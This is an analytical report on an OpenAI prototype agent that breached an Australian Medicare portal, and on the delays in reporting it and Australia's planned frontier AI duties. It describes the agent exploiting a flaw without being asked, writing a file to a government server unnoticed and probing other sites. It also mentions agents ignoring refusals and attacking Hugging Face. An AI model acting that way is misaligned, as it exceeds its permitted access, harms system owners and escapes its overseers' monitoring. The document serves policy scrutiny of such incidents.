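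The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", Information Age reported. He was probably right about the data, because the portal was an old system separate from Medicare's main ones. It is more worrying that an agent could write a file to a government server without anyone noticing at the time. Marles also described the agents' visits to three other government sites as apparently "entirely normal". The agents seem to have seen only public information on those sites, but they tried to get more from at least one.

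OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of its agents' training and evaluation runs, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare incident. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). They found the email almost 36 hours after OpenAI had sent it. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, heard about the breach on the weekend of 19 September and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He told the public on 24 September, from New York.

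The table divides the 97 days between the breach and the public announcement.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | OpenAI and, increasingly, the government |

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, and the 29 days are hard to excuse. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to check its findings, but it could have warned Services Australia that a website had a security flaw before it knew every detail. More than half of the delay came before the company had noticed anything. A deadline for reporting incidents would not have shortened that part, which only better monitoring of OpenAI's agents or the government's websites could have done.

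### Who knew what in Canberra

On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia. They show that the government was slow too. Services Australia's cybersecurity team found OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon but waited until Monday to begin checking whether the flaw was real. The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September with the help of penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission, and reported the incident to the Australian Cyber Security Centre that day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email.

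There are some excuses for this. A public inbox presumably gets plenty of false alarms, so staff had to check the claim, and they were repairing the system while they did. OpenAI had also presented the incident as a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it as one. A cybersecurity team would focus on the flaw in the website, whereas an AI specialist would have seen that it was more important that an AI agent had found and used the flaw without being asked.

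The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. That is a normal worry for political staff, but nobody outside the company and the government could judge whether the delay was reasonable until a senator asked for the papers.

OpenAI apologised in late September and promised to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). At the October hearing, the company admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He also said the company would support a mandatory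 reporting scheme in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both told Parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي بواسطة «OpenAI»* (2026). If they are right, OpenAI broke no reporting rule by waiting 29 days. It could also have said nothing, and the government might never have found out.

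### Could the institute have made a difference?

The institute had been open for 17 days when the agent entered the portal, so blaming it for the breach would be unfair. It is more useful to ask whether a fully staffed institute with the same functions could have helped.

| Function | Prevent the breach | Detect it | Speed up notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models and applications | Unlikely | No | No |
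| Help regulators and agencies respond to risks | Slightly, through advice on protecting websites from agents | No | Yes, by up to nine days |
| Shape international governance and work with foreign institutes | No | Only if another institute had known | Only if members had agreed to report incidents |

The institute's main technical job is testing, but the agent was a prototype that OpenAI was using internally, so an institute that tests models shortly before their release would not have seen it. With early access to a related model, it might have learned that such agents sometimes ignore a refusal, as the British learned when their test agents took unauthorised actions that summer. A general warning might have persuaded Services Australia to retire an old portal sooner, but it would hardly have changed what OpenAI did with its own prototype on a particular day.

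The institute doesn't monitor government networks either. The agencies themselves and the Signals Directorate do that, and neither seems to have noticed the intrusion. An evaluator with an employee's access to OpenAI would have had a better chance of noticing it. The evaluator couldn't have read billions of runs, but could have asked in June whether the company had an alarm for agents that entered other people's systems.

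The institute could have helped most as a point of contact. OpenAI's email might have reached the right people the same day if the company had known whom to call in Canberra. But Australia's published safety agreement was with Anthropic, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had a similar one with the institute. Even a perfect contact would have saved only part of the 14 days after the email and would not have shortened the 83 days before it.

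The institute's agreement with its British counterpart, signed in May, didn't help either. There is no sign that the British knew about the Medicare breach before the Australian government did.

The institute apparently had no part in discovering or confirming the breach. Services Australia examined the flaw, the Signals Directorate helped with the forensic work, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a "rapid review" of the government's response. The institute's biggest role came afterwards, when ministers decided it should test models for the new regulator.

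### What was already under way in July

In its reply to an earlier Senate inquiry, tabled on 1 April, the Australian Government said it was still relying on existing laws. Its policy began to change before anyone in Canberra knew about the breach.

On 15 July Albanese gave a speech on AI, which the law firm Baker McKenzie described as a significant shift (*Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). The government promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton introduced them as an extension of the country's expectations for data centres, and promised to avoid "undercutting conditions, dividing communities or damaging our environment". Five days later the government published its priorities for protecting consumers from AI. On 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email, both houses of Parliament set up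 a joint committee on AI (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026).

The breach did not cause Australia to start writing standards, but the July version looks different from the November one. Baker McKenzie's summary of the areas marked for possible reform lists copyright, national security, data sovereignty, consumer protection, deepfakes and cybersecurity, but not compulsory testing of frontier models. In the same month, Charlton was still arguing for rules applied by existing regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a plan for a new one.

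On 12 October the parliamentary committee sent Albanese early advice that cited the OpenAI breach as proof that Australia needed stronger safeguards for its data. It recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. According to Piper Alderman, each of the six duties in the plan that ministers announced four weeks later reflects a recommendation in that letter.

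Other events also pushed the government toward a regulator. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into several companies' systems that summer, and Albanese had joined the September call for control of frontier models. The government might therefore have proposed a regulator even without the breach. A comparison with Britain suggests it would not have, though this is only one case. The British government saw the same break-ins, had a much stronger institute to advise it and heard MPs ask for a regulator, but it had not announced a break-in at one of its own health websites, and at the end of November it was still asking companies to cooperate.

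Albanese called the incident "a clear illustration" of why Australia was establishing standards, which implies that the government had decided to establish them before the breach. The breach probably led the government to add a regulator and a reporting duty to the standards bill, and gave it a reason to hurry.

### The decisions of 10 November

On 10 November Albanese and three of his ministers announced that the government would write safety and security duties into law as part of the Australian AI Standards. Companies that develop frontier models and want to operate in Australia would have to:

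- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of those models;
- notify the government of incidents "rapidly";
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as the standards and the technology change.

A new regulator would enforce the duties, with "significant penalties" for companies that broke them. Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Okaz described the regulator as responsible for the evaluations, so the two bodies' roles may not be settled. If the institute does the testing, Australia's arrangement will be close to the one British MPs proposed.

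The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, though several commit it only to considering or exploring a measure. The recommendations include mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents, and legal protection for companies that report near misses. The reviewers also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, defended the idea by saying that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government hasn't released the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

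Under the planned duties, security controls might have prevented the June breach if they had included the kind of monitoring that OpenAI added later. If the law had given companies three days to report an incident, the Australian government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Independent evaluation would have helped only if it covered models that a company uses internally. The duty to keep controls in place at every stage suggests that the government means to include these models. The British committee that studied the same problem lists internal deployment among the gaps in the law, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

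### Still undecided in December

In early December 2026 there was no law and no published draft. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 but has not set a date for introducing it or for the duties to take effect.

It also hasn't decided which companies the law will cover. Its description of frontier AI, "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", is too vague to apply in court. Piper Alderman lists computing power, a model's abilities and a company's revenue among the possible tests. Computing power is the easiest to measure, and the EU uses it. But a computing threshold could miss a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking, and it would have to rise as ordinary models grew.

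Ministers haven't defined a "serious risk" or a reportable incident, or said how many hours or days "rapidly" means. The size of the penalties is also undecided, as is whether directors could be personally liable. The government has apparently not published a budget for the regulator, or any increase in the institute's budget for its new work.

The parliamentary committee published its final report, with 46 non-binding recommendations to the government, around 24 November. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants to fill some of these gaps with clear deadlines for reporting incidents, more money for the institute, and evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". It also wants a standing parliamentary committee on AI.

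### The objections

The duties would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, and the leading developers are all foreign. The OpenAI agent could have reached the Medicare portal even if the company had no office in Sydney. A developer with no Australian business could cause the same kind of breach and then ignore the regulator.

This objection is weaker against the companies most likely to cause trouble soon. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney and has Australian customers it would not want to lose. The committee suggests that companies that train their models abroad could satisfy the law with evaluations done through the network of safety institutes. That would spare them from repeating the same test in every country. But the network's members have no duty to share their results. Australian law could also require an American company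 to admit testers while its own government asks it to keep foreigners out, like the request that ended Britain's early access in September. The company would probably obey its own government, even if Australia fined it.

Criminal law has a similar problem. In September Marles said the government was still working out whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law. In November reporters asked Albanese whether the company had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law, and he didn't answer directly. Several Australian experts had called for a prosecution. A prosecution would be difficult under laws written for human hackers, because prosecutors usually have to show that somebody intended the intrusion, and OpenAI says nobody did. The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm would avoid that difficulty.

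The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set requirements for the people who test models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The question is fair, though a professional body has an interest in setting qualifications.

Suppose, for illustration, that companies release 24 frontier models a year between them, and that a proper evaluation takes five testers three weeks. Testing every model would take 360 person-weeks, or about eight people working full time. The institute's present budget might support ten to fifteen testers, so compulsory tests would take up more than half of their time, leaving the rest for research, advising agencies and investigating incidents. Companies might also release several models in the same month. The law could therefore give the institute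 access to more models but make it less likely to find problems in each one.

The government could get round this by letting the institute approve outside evaluators and check their work, charging the companies a fee, or accepting British tests where they exist. The committee's embedded evaluators need not all be Australian officials. Money alone won't be enough, because experienced testers are scarce.

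Companies may also be less candid with the institute in its new role than they are with testers who have no power to punish them. The committee proposes extending what Australian law calls limited-use protections. Regulators could not use the information in a company's compulsory incident report to penalise the company, but they could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on other evidence. In the Medicare case, the regulator could not have fined OpenAI based on its email but could have used the server's records. This seems a good compromise, because a government can't repair the damage from a breach it doesn't know about. The November announcement didn't mention these protections, although the rapid review had recommended exploring something similar.

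Some people fear that the rules will drive away investment, which matters to a government that is trying to attract data centres. Ministers reply that the duties will build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Albanese said that "social licence", meaning public acceptance, was "absolutely critical", and many Australians object to the data centres' use of power. The companies' complaints also suggest that safety rules are not their main concern. They have welcomed a duty to report incidents, and the barrier to training in Australia that they raised with the committee was copyright. However, reporting an incident is a small burden, and the companies' view of compulsory evaluation will not be clear until the government proposes one that could delay a launch.

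Finally, a regulator can't fix the government's own websites. The breached portal was outdated, and Gallagher has asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform. In October the government had to take several other websites offline after foreign researchers used AI to find serious flaws in a common programming language. Marles said the rapid review had found "really good cybersecurity protections", which is hard to reconcile with an intrusion that apparently went unnoticed for almost twelve weeks. Repairing old systems would protect Australians from human criminals as well as from AI agents whose developers don't answer to an Australian regulator.

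### Would Singapore or India have heard sooner?

Singapore's laws probably would not have required anyone to report the breach. The country's cybersecurity law requires the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems, to report attacks quickly. A portal for health statistics would probably not qualify, and the duty falls on the victim, who in this case didn't know about the breach. Singapore's data protection law requires companies to report serious breaches of personal data, but OpenAI's agent apparently saw no personal data. Wong acknowledged in October that near misses might not trigger any existing duty.

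Singapore's agreement with OpenAI is about using AI and would not have helped. Anthropic's promise to tell governments about worrying incidents is closer to what Singapore would need, but it is voluntary and has no deadline.

India has a stronger rule. In April 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, ordered companies, data centres and government bodies to report certain cyber incidents, including unauthorised access to computer systems, within six hours of noticing them. It is unclear whether the order requires a company to report an incident that its own software caused on someone else's computer. If the order covered OpenAI, the company would have had to report the breach on about 12 August, 29 days before it did. India would still have had to persuade OpenAI, an American company, that the order applied to it.

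The Indian rule would more certainly have helped after the email arrived. An Indian agency would have had to tell CERT-In within six hours of reading it, whereas Services Australia took four days to tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre. But no rule in any of the three countries would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done.
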